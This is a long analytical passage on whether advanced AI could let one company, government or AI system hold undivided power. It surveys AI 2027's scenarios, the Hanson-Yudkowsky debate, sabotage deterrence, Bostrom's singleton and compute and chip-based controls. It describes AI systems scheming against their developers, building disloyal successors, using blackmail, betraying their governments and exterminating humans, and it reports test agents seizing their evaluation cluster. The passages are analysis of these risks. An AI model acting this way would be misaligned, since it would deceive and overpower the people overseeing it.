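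The second purpose is the easiest to interpret too broadly. A nervous holder might see any large organisation as a future competitor, even a church or a trade union that could not defeat a state with a robot army. The three purposes also don't prevent a holder from watching more than it needs to.

### Coercive and quiet versions

In the openly coercive version, the ruler cancels elections, closes the courts and sends an AI security service to arrest opponents. *AI 2027* adds that such a ruler could discard even the loyalists who helped him into power, once machines can do their jobs. Acting openly puts the ruler at a disadvantage during the takeover, because opponents at home and abroad can see who is taking power and may act while they still can.

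In Hadshar's quiet scenario, which opens the 80,000 Hours interview, the United States still holds elections. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, relying more and more on biased AI systems run by big technology companies, so the nominees are people the companies approve of. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins. Voters go along with this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

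She imagines the oligarchs gaining power by turning public opinion against their opponents and making deals, more than by building robot armies. In milder versions, a fairly broad set of organisations shares power, which would not be total enclosure because no single holder could shut out the others. She is also not confident that people would stay comfortable. She takes seriously the possibility of mass starvation once people can no longer earn wages, and notes that rich countries already let people in poor countries starve when preventing it would cost them little.

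The discreet machine enforcer that Bostrom imagined would instead be quiet because it had little to hide. It would not necessarily try to expand its powers, as large human bureaucracies tend to, and it might even make the society inside it more diverse if that served its goals. In a singleton of this general kind, the inhabitants or their elected representatives could set the goals.

Hadshar's and Bostrom's versions could look alike for years to the people living in them, with regular elections, rising incomes and few police. They would differ when a large majority wanted something that the people or machines in control did not. Under Bostrom's enforcer, the majority would get its way unless the proposal conflicted with one of the background conditions, such as a ban on certain weapons. In Hadshar's America, the proposal would never reach the ballot, and most voters would not know that anyone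 had stopped it.

### Who holds power in *AI 2027*

Both endings of *AI 2027* begin with the same decision in October 2027. A committee of OpenBrain leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, the AI system that does most of the company's research. OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect that Agent-4 is working against them, but a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind.

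In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain soon replaces Agent-4 with systems that people can understand better. The president closes the trailing American projects and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The committee grows to 10 to 20 members, about half technology executives and half officials, including the president. Changing the AI systems' instructions requires the whole committee's approval, and members can read each other's conversations with the systems, so that nobody can plot with superhuman help.

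The American and Chinese AI systems then negotiate a treaty. They design a new system to enforce it, even against later orders or attempts at retraining, and both countries replace their chips with ones that can run only that system. China's leaders do not know that their own AI has betrayed them. In 2030 a bloodless coup overthrows their government, and countries join a federal world government that carries United Nations branding but is obviously under American control. At home, a superintelligent surveillance system mostly limits itself to fighting real crime.

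*AI 2027* leaves open who rules after that. The committee lets the 2028 election be mostly fair, but it still controls the machines. Sooner or later the public would notice and demand that power back, and the committee would have to give it up or end democracy. If its members disagreed, some might go to Congress or the press, and control could pass to Congress and eventually to the public. But some members might want to rule or fear what investigators would find in their past.

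In the race ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain. Agent-5 gets its way through good advice and traded favours, and only occasionally resorts to something like blackmail. Officials still approve the important decisions, but almost always accept its recommendations. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart agree on a joint successor, which has no rival. Humans live comfortably on a basic income until mid-2030, when the joint successor kills nearly all of them with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

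A footnote to the race ending compares the two outcomes using C. S. Lewis's term "conditioners". In *The Abolition of Man*, Lewis used it for people with the power to shape all later generations as they please. Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart have that power in the race ending, and the committee has it in the slowdown ending.

The scenario's timeline has held up less well than its structure. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, or in April 2028 in the slowdown ending. According to a note added in November 2025, 2027 was the authors' most likely single year at publication, and their median estimates were somewhat later. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not intervened. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, still credits it with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026.

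The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) also shortens OpenBrain's lead. In the original scenario, its competitors are three to nine months behind. The 2026 paper notes that several companies were competing for first place at the start of that year, and it gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only one month behind. With three companies so close, a government that wanted a single project would have to choose one and close the others, as the president does in the slowdown ending.

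### What residents could choose and could not undo

Residents of a quiet enclosure could keep a good deal of freedom. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, some people take makeshift government jobs, others live on a generous basic income, and some turn to religion or reject consumerism. Everyone can consult a superintelligent adviser that tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics".

Plan A would leave people at least as much. In that scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, but a citizens' dividend more than covers everyone's material needs (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). People also keep their governments. Alexander separates a "policy layer", which humans still run, from a "sovereignty layer", which passes to AI systems around 2040 if everyone is very sure that they are safe. A president would still make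 the day-to-day decisions, but if he tried to stage a coup with nuclear weapons, the AI system in charge of the missiles would refuse.

Changing who holds power would be much harder. Workers can strike today because employers need them. A government can lock people up, but it cannot transfer their ability to work to someone else. Hadshar expects workers to lose this leverage once AI can do everything of economic value. Residents could vote, but in her scenario their votes no longer affect the decisions that matter. They also could not set up an alternative, for the reasons the engineer discovered.

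The inhabitants of a bad singleton would also have nowhere else to go. Bostrom noted that in a world of many states, a badly run state is overtaken by its competitors, its people emigrate, foreign powers may intervene, and new technology and the example of happier countries come in from abroad. None of this would help people living under a bad singleton.

The terms that the holder set at the start would determine what residents could undo. *AGI and Lock-in* includes democratic decision-making among the goals that an AI-run institution could preserve. An institution can also resist every kind of change except the decisions of certain people. If those people were the whole electorate, voters could still repeal a ban or remove a ruler. Under Plan A, the United States or China could leave the agreement at any time before the handover. After the handover, a government that wanted to leave would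 first have to persuade the AI systems that control its missiles.

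## The case that power stays divided

A holder can refuse everyone else chips, electricity and licences only after it has got ahead of them. Sceptics doubt that anyone will get that far, arguing that improvements leak to competitors, institutions take years to change how they work, rivals can attack a project before it wins, and governments can restrain companies.

### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated sudden AI takeover on a shared blog in late 2008, and again in 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript. They disagreed less about how fast change would come than about where it would happen. Hanson also expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but he wrote in a later post on his blog, Overcoming Bias,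 that he expects it across the world rather than in one main system. Yudkowsky thought one small project might get far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that builds tools that improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, even when they are correct, because most tools also need thousands of small insights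 that accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also compared the three largest jumps in economic growth. Early humans displaced their closest relatives, who could neither copy them nor trade with them. About half of the spread of farming came from farmers taking territory, and half from neighbours who copied them or interbred with them. Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution, but it did not take over the world. He thought the first movers' advantage shrank mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

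Leaks limit a lead even when every team has secrets. If one team has 30 insights that its competitor lacks, the competitor probably has 30 of its own, and both sets are spreading. One team gets far ahead only when a single insight matters more than all the others. Hanson listed other conditions that would widen the winner's margin, including earlier wins that make later ones easier, resources that are easy to seize and defend, and legal barriers to sharing. Some of these describe AI better now than they did in 2008, because revenue from one model helps pay for the next and export controls on chips are a legal barrier.

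Yudkowsky replied that companies that spend more on secrecy can keep secrets, as the US National Security Agency does. He also thought Engelbart was the wrong comparison, because better tools did little to improve the minds using them, whereas an AI system could improve its own ability to make improvements. His favourite precedent was the human brain, which gave humans complete dominance over chimpanzees. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (Overcoming Bias, 2011), Hanson answered that humans won by accumulating knowledge through language and culture, which needs no great advance in brain design.

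This reflected a disagreement about what intelligence is. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, whose design somebody could greatly improve. Hanson compared it to the quality of a city, which depends on thousands of separate things. He took the same view of insects in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Researchers might claim to have reproduced an insect's core functions, he argued, but most of its intelligence lies in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings.

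Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI system's capability to grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky said this misrepresented his view. He imagined that reaching a critical point would take some years of work, after which the system would gain two to six orders of magnitude before mastering nanotechnology, and more afterward. A takeoff lasting two years would still support his argument.

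A reader of the 2011 post suggested that the owner of one AI could pull ahead even if Hanson is right about innovation and all insights are small. The first AI to surpass every human researcher might find ten or 100 times as many insights per week as the best human, so its owner would not need a great discovery. This scenario fits current AI development better than the lone genius in a basement does, but it works only if competitors do not get similar machines soon afterwards.

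The two men later argued over AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without human examples and beat the versions that had used them. Yudkowsky counted it as strong evidence for sudden jumps. Hanson thought one large advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of how large advances usually are, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. He proposed a test on the blog Overcoming Bias. Citations are spread among papers in much the same way in most fields, so if machine learning advances in unusually large steps, a few of its papers should attract an unusually large share of citations. He expected to find no such pattern.

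One of his readers pointed out a weakness in the test. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and none of them alone added to the explosive yield, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. Research can therefore advance in small steps while its military effect arrives all at once, and citation counts would not reveal this.

In *Foom Update* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), Hanson noted that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best, which he called weak evidence against one system ending up vastly ahead. *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) quotes him putting the probability of the classic takeover scenario at "much less than one percent". He reasoned that it is rare for a single advance to be very large, for a technology to improve almost every ability, or for a powerful technology to stay secret inside one project, so a technology with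 all three properties must be rarer still.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* records an exchange in which a critic could not see how anyone could be more than 90% sure that AI progress would stay at a survivable pace. Hanson answered that the critic had only appealed to uncertainty and had offered no basis except history for estimating rates of progress. He has a point, but his figure of under 1% covers only a system that grows from almost nothing, changes its goals radically and escapes its owners' notice. A very large company that shared power with a government, like the fictional Apex AI, would not need any of that to happen.

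His historical premise has also weakened. In Overcoming Bias' *AI Risk, Again*, he relied on the pattern that ventures and innovations have always been small compared with the world economy. The leading AI companies are still small by that measure, but their combined budgets are larger than the Apollo programme's, so they do not have to start with few resources.

### From capability to power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even an AI system far better than its competitors might not make its owner powerful. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They separate inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from getting people to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a laboratory controls only the first stage.

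Electric motors show why new technologies spread slowly. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they rearranged the factory around many small motors and retrained the workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar delays, especially in medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill. A model may pass a professional examination and still be too unreliable to do the job.

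Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People decide how much power to give a capable system, and can limit its access, audit its work, and require human approval for important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will ever greatly outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, the company with the best model has a valuable product but no way to make a government ministry obey it.

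*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* places such views under a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over many human tasks without giving anyone the military technology to prevail over everyone else. Some of them still worry about concentrated wealth and mass manipulation. They can also believe that AI is progressing quickly. The writer Sebastian Mallaby, interviewed in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* (2026), said that the frontier was accelerating very fast but that companies would need a long time to reorganise around it. AI already helps greatly with writing code and is starting to help in law and call centres, but driverless taxis are still not everywhere, years after people promised them.

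James Pethokoukis, who publishes that newsletter, accepts in *Superintelligence soon* (2026) that superintelligence may come soon but treats the economic premise of *AI 2040* as absurd. That scenario has the economy growing by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037. If growth stays well below such rates, the leader in AI will find it harder to turn good software into power stations and factories before anyone can react.

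The podcast host Prakash Narayanan (not the computer scientist) makes a more combative version of the argument. He expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, yet puts the chance of AI doom by 2050 at zero. According to Shapira's summary in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* (2026), he reasons that AI is a game with many players and that somebody has to pay for every data centre. A market restrains a company that has to find customers and investors, but it offers no protection once one buyer controls most of the money or can order the data centres to serve it.

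The main difficulty for the slow-adoption argument is that a developer can start the software loop, in which AI improves AI, without waiting for hospitals and factories to adopt the technology. Only its own research staff need to use it, and they are unusually willing. The resulting system may then gain some kinds of power that don't depend on wider adoption, such as the ability to hack other organisations.

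Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, develops this reply in three lectures. He once thought a dominant firm would probably lose its assets to force, but now takes seriously the possibility that AI systems could overthrow a government as early as next year. He describes their advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. He also cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. Christiano thinks an attempted takeover would follow nearly the same course, except that these agents neither saw humans as obstacles nor wanted to take over completely.

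The incident shows that AI systems can gain access that nobody meant to give them. It is much weaker evidence that they could keep control of a country, which would require people or machines to keep obeying them. Christiano also writes about a takeover by AI systems, and an executive who wanted to rule through such systems would first have to make them obey.

Narayanan and Kapoor have narrowed their disagreement with people who expect rapid change. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with members of the AI Futures Project, both groups agree that AI will remain a normal technology until it becomes a strong form of general intelligence, and that such an intelligence would not be normal if somebody developed and deployed it soon. They still disagree about how soon that could happen.

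### Rivals who attack first

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor reject. They think a state whose AI systems did the work of improving AI might gain a monopoly on power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that rival states would see this possibility too and would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

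A rival could begin with espionage and then covertly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, missiles. It could do this even if its own AI lagged behind. The paper recommends that states make these steps clear to one another and put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

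The credibility of the threat depends on how sure a rival has to be before it acts. Let p be the chance that the project would lead to domination if left alone, and s the chance that an attack would prevent this. If D is the harm of being dominated and C the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation, an attack is worthwhile when

p × s × D > C.

Suppose a missile strike has a 60% chance of stopping the project and would harm the rival that launches it half as much as being dominated would. The rival should strike only if it is more than 83% sure that the project would otherwise succeed. Covert sabotage might work only 30% of the time, but if it did the rival only 3% as much harm as being dominated, the rival would need to be only 10% sure. These numbers are invented, but they show why deniable sabotage that does the rival little harm is a more credible threat than a strike on a nuclear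 power. The threat is weakest once sabotage has failed, because the rival would need to be nearly certain before going further, and by then it may be too late.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warn that sabotaging an AI project risks escalation. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice. Sabotage is preventive, so the attacker has to move first, based on a judgement about what the other side's computers are going to do.

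In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies who count chips and data centres may miss an algorithmic breakthrough, or think they see one that has not happened. Companies hand their research to AI systems one task at a time, so an intelligence explosion, unlike a missile test, may have no clear starting date. A rival that waits for clear proof may therefore act too late.

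Hanson and Yudkowsky had a short version of this argument in 2008. Hanson said that if a takeoff lasted two years and people could see it after one, the world might have a year to destroy the AI system. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Today's large data centres are much easier to find than the small project they had in mind, but it is still hard to tell from outside what the computers are doing.

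The leader might also become able to defend itself against the threat. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He would offer rivals a settlement once the United States was clearly going to win, partly to avoid last-ditch sabotage. But rivals would have the strongest reason to attack just before that point, and they would not know exactly when it would come.

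In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson warned that talk of winner-take-all technology could itself lead to war. People who expect a total war have a reason to stop trading and start fighting, even if the technology would have allowed many winners. Yudkowsky agreed that expectations could have this effect where sharing would keep everyone at the same level. But he thought AI was probably a technology in which one participant could pull away even after sharing everything up to that point.

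### Courts, regulators and the state as holder

Companies also face a more ordinary obstacle, the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI laboratories. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September 2026, and Axios reported that it had been under way for weeks. The inquiry concerns possible risks to consumers, according to an Associated Press headline that Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* (2026). The agency can compel companies to produce internal documents, which could reveal much more than they publish, but the inquiry does not yet limit anyone's power.

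The European Union has more specific powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order its maker to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine the maker up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that wants European customers therefore has to satisfy a regulator that its own government does not control. But the Act deals mainly with models on the European market. A developer in California that kept its best system for its own research would be much harder to reach.

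Antitrust law can go further and break a company up, but it is slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A court found Google liable in August 2024 and in September 2025 ordered it to share some of its data, but did not make it sell the Chrome browser. That took nearly five years, longer than *AI 2027* allows for the path from the AI agents of 2025 to superintelligence.

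Governments can move much faster when they skip the courts. In July 2026, *AI #175*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi, reported that Anthropic's Fable model had returned after a few weeks. It described a precedent that the American government may apply export controls to AI models, or order a company to take one down at 90 minutes' notice. It said the order in this case rested on a misunderstanding. OpenAI was still waiting for a verdict on GPT-5.6 and was talking about giving away 5% of the company.

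That episode is good evidence against the idea that an AI company could ignore its government. It is also the best evidence for the reply that a state strong enough to check every company may come to hold undivided power itself. A government that can withdraw any model within two hours already has part of the licensing power that total enclosure requires. The committee in *AI 2027*, on which the president sits, could come to hold undivided power, an outcome Pethokoukis describes as basically dictatorial.

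A legal check keeps power divided only if somebody can also check the government. A court can overturn an FTC order, and a newly elected legislature can change the agency's powers. An informal demand backed by the threat of a shutdown is harder to challenge, because the company may prefer to comply. The AI companies' promise at the White House in September 2026 to police themselves does not help much, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

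Cryptography could hinder a state that tried to control everything from the centre, and Bostrom thought this obstacle might grow as more of people's lives and the economy moved online. Encryption would let researchers exchange methods that the authorities wanted to suppress, and let dissidents organise. But it would not hide a data centre's electricity use or supply anyone with chips. A singleton that needed to block only large computing projects could do so without reading private messages.

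### Which steps the objections deny

Hanson objects to step 3 of the self-reinforcing argument, the prediction that the leader's extra compute and electricity will widen its lead faster than rivals can copy it. He can accept step 1, that AI will do much of the work of improving AI, if many developers get such systems at about the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that steps 2 and 4 will happen quickly. They doubt that better models will soon bring in the money and physical capacity for runaway expansion, or that institutions will soon let machines replace soldiers, police and officials.

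According to the argument from deterrence by sabotage, the first three steps are possible, but rivals will interrupt them, so the leader will never reach step 5, in which it controls automated force and uses it to stop competitors. Courts and regulators also make step 5 harder, but only when the would-be holder is a company. Cryptography affects step 6, because a holder that cannot read engineers' messages to one another will keep losing some of its advantage to copying.

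## The case for a single authority, and the danger in building one

Divided power protects people from a single ruler, but it also means nobody can make every state and company stop doing something dangerous. Some writers think this weakness could eventually destroy civilisation. They want an authority that could forbid a few things everywhere, which would need much of the machinery of total enclosure.

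### Four problems for a divided world

Bostrom lists four problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve, of which arms races are the most familiar. Each state arms because the others do. All of them pay for weapons even if no war follows, and a war with powerful enough weapons could end in extinction. An authority above the states could ban the weapons and check that nobody built them.

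A race to colonise space would be similar. Bostrom cites a model by Hanson, which predicts that without a singleton, competing colonists would use up the resources of space in their hurry to expand.

Extreme inequality fits less obviously on the list. A state, a small group or one person might gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the resources. Because the winner might then form a singleton, this looks like an argument against having one. Bostrom answers that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

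The last problem is harmful evolution. Competition favours whatever spreads fastest, whether or not it is good. For example, if firms run by joyless machines outcompeted all others, such machines might eventually fill the world. A singleton could change the rules so that competition rewarded something better.

The argument from arms races is the strongest, because states have run such races many times. The problems of space and evolution could wait for a later century. The argument from inequality holds only if someone is likely to gain a decisive lead, which Hanson and other sceptics deny.

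### The vulnerable world

Bostrom gives a more urgent argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not keep the secret for long, because others would rediscover it, and no government could confiscate all the glass and metal. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and he thinks humanity was simply lucky that these are hard to produce.

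His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition,

- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law,
- the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and
- people and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

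He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

If individuals could cause mass destruction, states would need preventive policing, meaning surveillance close enough to stop anyone who started preparing an attack. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, the world would need global governance to keep states from using it. An easily made pathogen would require both, because one country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others.

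The policing would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which is over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. If 8,000 people could each destroy a city, police who stopped 99% of them would still fail to save 80 cities. They would have to stop about 99.99% for the expected loss to be less than one city.

Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output.

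This is far more intrusive than the surveillance in *AGI and Lock-in*, where a dominant institution mainly watches for weapons of mass destruction and large rivals. The difference comes from how easy the dangerous technology is to make. As long as the most capable AI needs large data centres, inspectors can monitor those without monitoring people's homes.

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too heavily on governance. The nuclear record partly supports both Hanson and Bostrom. Bostrom points out that both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could annihilate them yet achieved only limited disarmament, even though scrapping most of their weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. But without a world authority, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945,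 and only nine states have them. The difficulty of making the bombs may explain much of that success.

Bostrom also worries that a worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. He therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby, though he accepts that this would make oppression more likely. He adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, a single superpower could in theory be enough if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

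Bostrom does not judge whether the case for such powers outweighs the case against them. His argument supports using them only to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. But an institution that could overrule the strongest state on pathogens could probably overrule it on taxes or elections too.

### If the authority goes bad

When a state goes bad, foreign competition, emigration, intervention and the example of other countries limit the damage, but a bad singleton would have no outside world to provide these checks. In Bostrom's words, "All the eggs are in one basket." He adds in the 2019 paper that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, political progress might end permanently, because the government might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way. Intense surveillance would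 also help despots put down rebellions and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone.

As a partial remedy, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different kinds of society within its borders so that people could still compare them. This would help a well-meaning ruler notice mistakes, but it would not protect against a malicious ruler, who could abolish the variety.

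Building a singleton could also do harm. A nation that tried to create one by force would face powerful opponents, and the attempt might cause the war that the singleton was supposed to prevent. Bostrom notes that trying to stop a singleton from forming could sometimes be just as dangerous.

The choice is partly between a recurring risk and a one-time risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a divided world has a 0.5% chance of devastation each year, while a singleton would remove that risk but has a 25% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The divided world looks slightly safer over 50 years, with about a 22% chance of devastation, but the singleton looks better over a century, when that chance rises to about 39%. However, a civilisation could recover from some of the disasters that Bostrom counts as devastation, but not from a tyranny assumed to be permanent. A divided world also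 keeps the option of creating a singleton later, when people may know how to make a safer one.

### Why compute is the place to apply control

Many people who want central control of AI would stop well short of a singleton. They usually start with compute because it is easier to detect and withhold than data or algorithms. The United Nations brief, written by independent scientists on its advisory board, adds that a few companies control most compute and that it can be measured. Regulators can therefore set numerical rules, such as a limit on the operations used in a training run.

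*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that human talent is much harder to measure, and compares compute to uranium. The analogy fits training better than use. A bomb consumes its uranium, but a trained model can run repeatedly, and once its developer has published it, many people can run copies on their own machines. Control of compute is therefore a strong check on who can build the next frontier model, but it does little to limit who uses the previous one.

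Much of this control could operate through the companies that rent out data centres. The UN brief describes a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The data-centre company would check that notification before giving the developer access. The system would at first cover only very large training runs but could grow into a licensing scheme.

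*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could probably tell from their billing and technical records whether a customer was training a frontier model and how much compute it had used. They could not tell what data the customer used, or whether it had run a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. The paper also proposes that the companies enforce the rules by refusing service to unlicensed developers, much as airlines refuse to board some passengers.

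Such a scheme tends to expand. If one country requires licences, developers can rent machines in another, so Heim and colleagues conclude that success depends on many countries adopting the scheme. The members then have a safety reason to bring in any country that stays out. The more complete the scheme, the more useful it would be to anyone who took it over.

The engineer who tried to build a rival model under total enclosure would face the same first obstacle here, because a data-centre company would still ask for her licence. Her chances would depend on whether the licensing office had to follow published safety criteria, whether a court could overrule it, and whether she could apply elsewhere. These safeguards don't depend on the technology, so a new ruler could abolish the court and keep the register.

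### Rules inside the chip

A government could also build the rules into the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a small "Guarantee Processor" that monitors what an AI chip does and checks it against a set of rules. A secure enclosure would protect the processor and the chip from tampering.

Suppose a treaty limits the size of training runs. Thousands of chips share the work of a run, so its size cannot be measured from any single chip. The processors would therefore exchange authenticated messages and add up the operations on all the chips. If the developer only had to prove what it had already done, an enclosure that reveals tampering would be enough. If it had to make a promise about future use, the owner might decide to break it and cut the processor out, so the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently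 before an intruder could get past the rules.

A simpler version uses firmware, the low-level software that operates a device. The chip would keep working only if the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renewed its licence, which they might do only after auditors had seen evidence that the owner was following the rules. Engineers could introduce this sooner, but someone with physical access to the chip could defeat it more easily.

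Processors that can confirm compliance with a limit on training, without revealing how a model was built, could reduce the need for a central authority. Two rival governments that would never admit each other's inspectors could use these processors to verify that both were keeping to the limit, and would not need a higher authority to enforce it.

But the devices are not ready. Petrie and Aarne wanted them in large-scale use by 2027, but they estimate fully integrated hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development once a manufacturer starts serious work. If work started at the end of 2026, that would happen between late 2030 and late 2034. Parts added to existing chips could arrive sooner. The UN brief reports that experts disagree widely about whether such hardware could verify an agreement between states. Optimists expect production at scale within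 two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible.

### Who could change the rules

AI will change, and so will governments' needs, so Petrie and Aarne want the rules on the chips to be updatable. A chip would accept an update only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance approved it. An update could also change who has to approve later updates. Whoever controls enough of these approvals could therefore control every chip in the system without owning any.

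A single key-holder could let itself train models of any size and lower the limit for everyone else. Requiring several key-holders to agree makes harmful changes like this harder, but it also makes necessary changes harder. The table compares four arrangements using invented probabilities, with each key-holder independently having a 10% chance of being corrupt enough to approve a harmful change and a 20% chance of refusing a needed one.

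| Approvals required | Chance that a harmful change passes | Chance that a needed change fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 36% |
| 3 of 5 | about 0.9% | about 6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | about 67% |

Requiring three of five approvals is safer than relying on a single key-holder in both respects, but only if the key-holders are independent. If one government can pressure all five, or if all five take advice from the same compromised AI system, the chance of a harmful change rises back towards 10%. China's leaders make a mistake of this kind in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, when they accept treaty chips negotiated by an AI system that has betrayed them.

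Key-holders might also use a legitimate vote to end the arrangement. If three of five can change any rule, they can reduce the number of approvals required to one. The rules about who holds keys therefore need better protection than ordinary limits on training. Petrie and Aarne's design allows for this, because different kinds of update can require different approvals.

Requiring every key-holder's approval gives the best protection against a harmful update, but if licences expire and each renewal needs the same approval, any one key-holder can shut down everybody's AI by refusing. Permanent licences would avoid this, but then nobody could quickly stop a dangerous system. A compromise might let two key-holders order a short stop and require four to extend it.

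A backdoor in the chips would make all these voting rules useless, so Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to inspect the design for one. Even then, the rules would apply only to chips that contain the device, and the manufacturer might make some without it.

### One AI project or several

A government that wanted tight control could go further and merge the country's leading AI companies into one project. The government would have fewer sites to guard and fewer employees to vet, and the project could pause for safety tests without losing customers to a domestic competitor that skipped them.

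The time gained could be valuable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a scenario in which the last century's events happen within a decade. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the Americans would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

But a merger would end only the domestic race. Foreign governments would still be competing, and might see the merger as a bid for domination. Putting all the best research in one project would also give spies and saboteurs a single target, and a mistake in the project's training methods could affect every important system in the country.

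The greater danger is political, because a single project removes the checks that competition provides. When several companies compete, a ministry that distrusts one company's AI adviser can compare its advice with another's. Researchers who object to an order can move to a rival, and one company's tools might discover hidden loyalties in another company's model. With a single project, the outcome depends on whoever sits on its governing council. In Hadshar's story about Apex AI, the company gains its hold on the state after the government has merged the industry.

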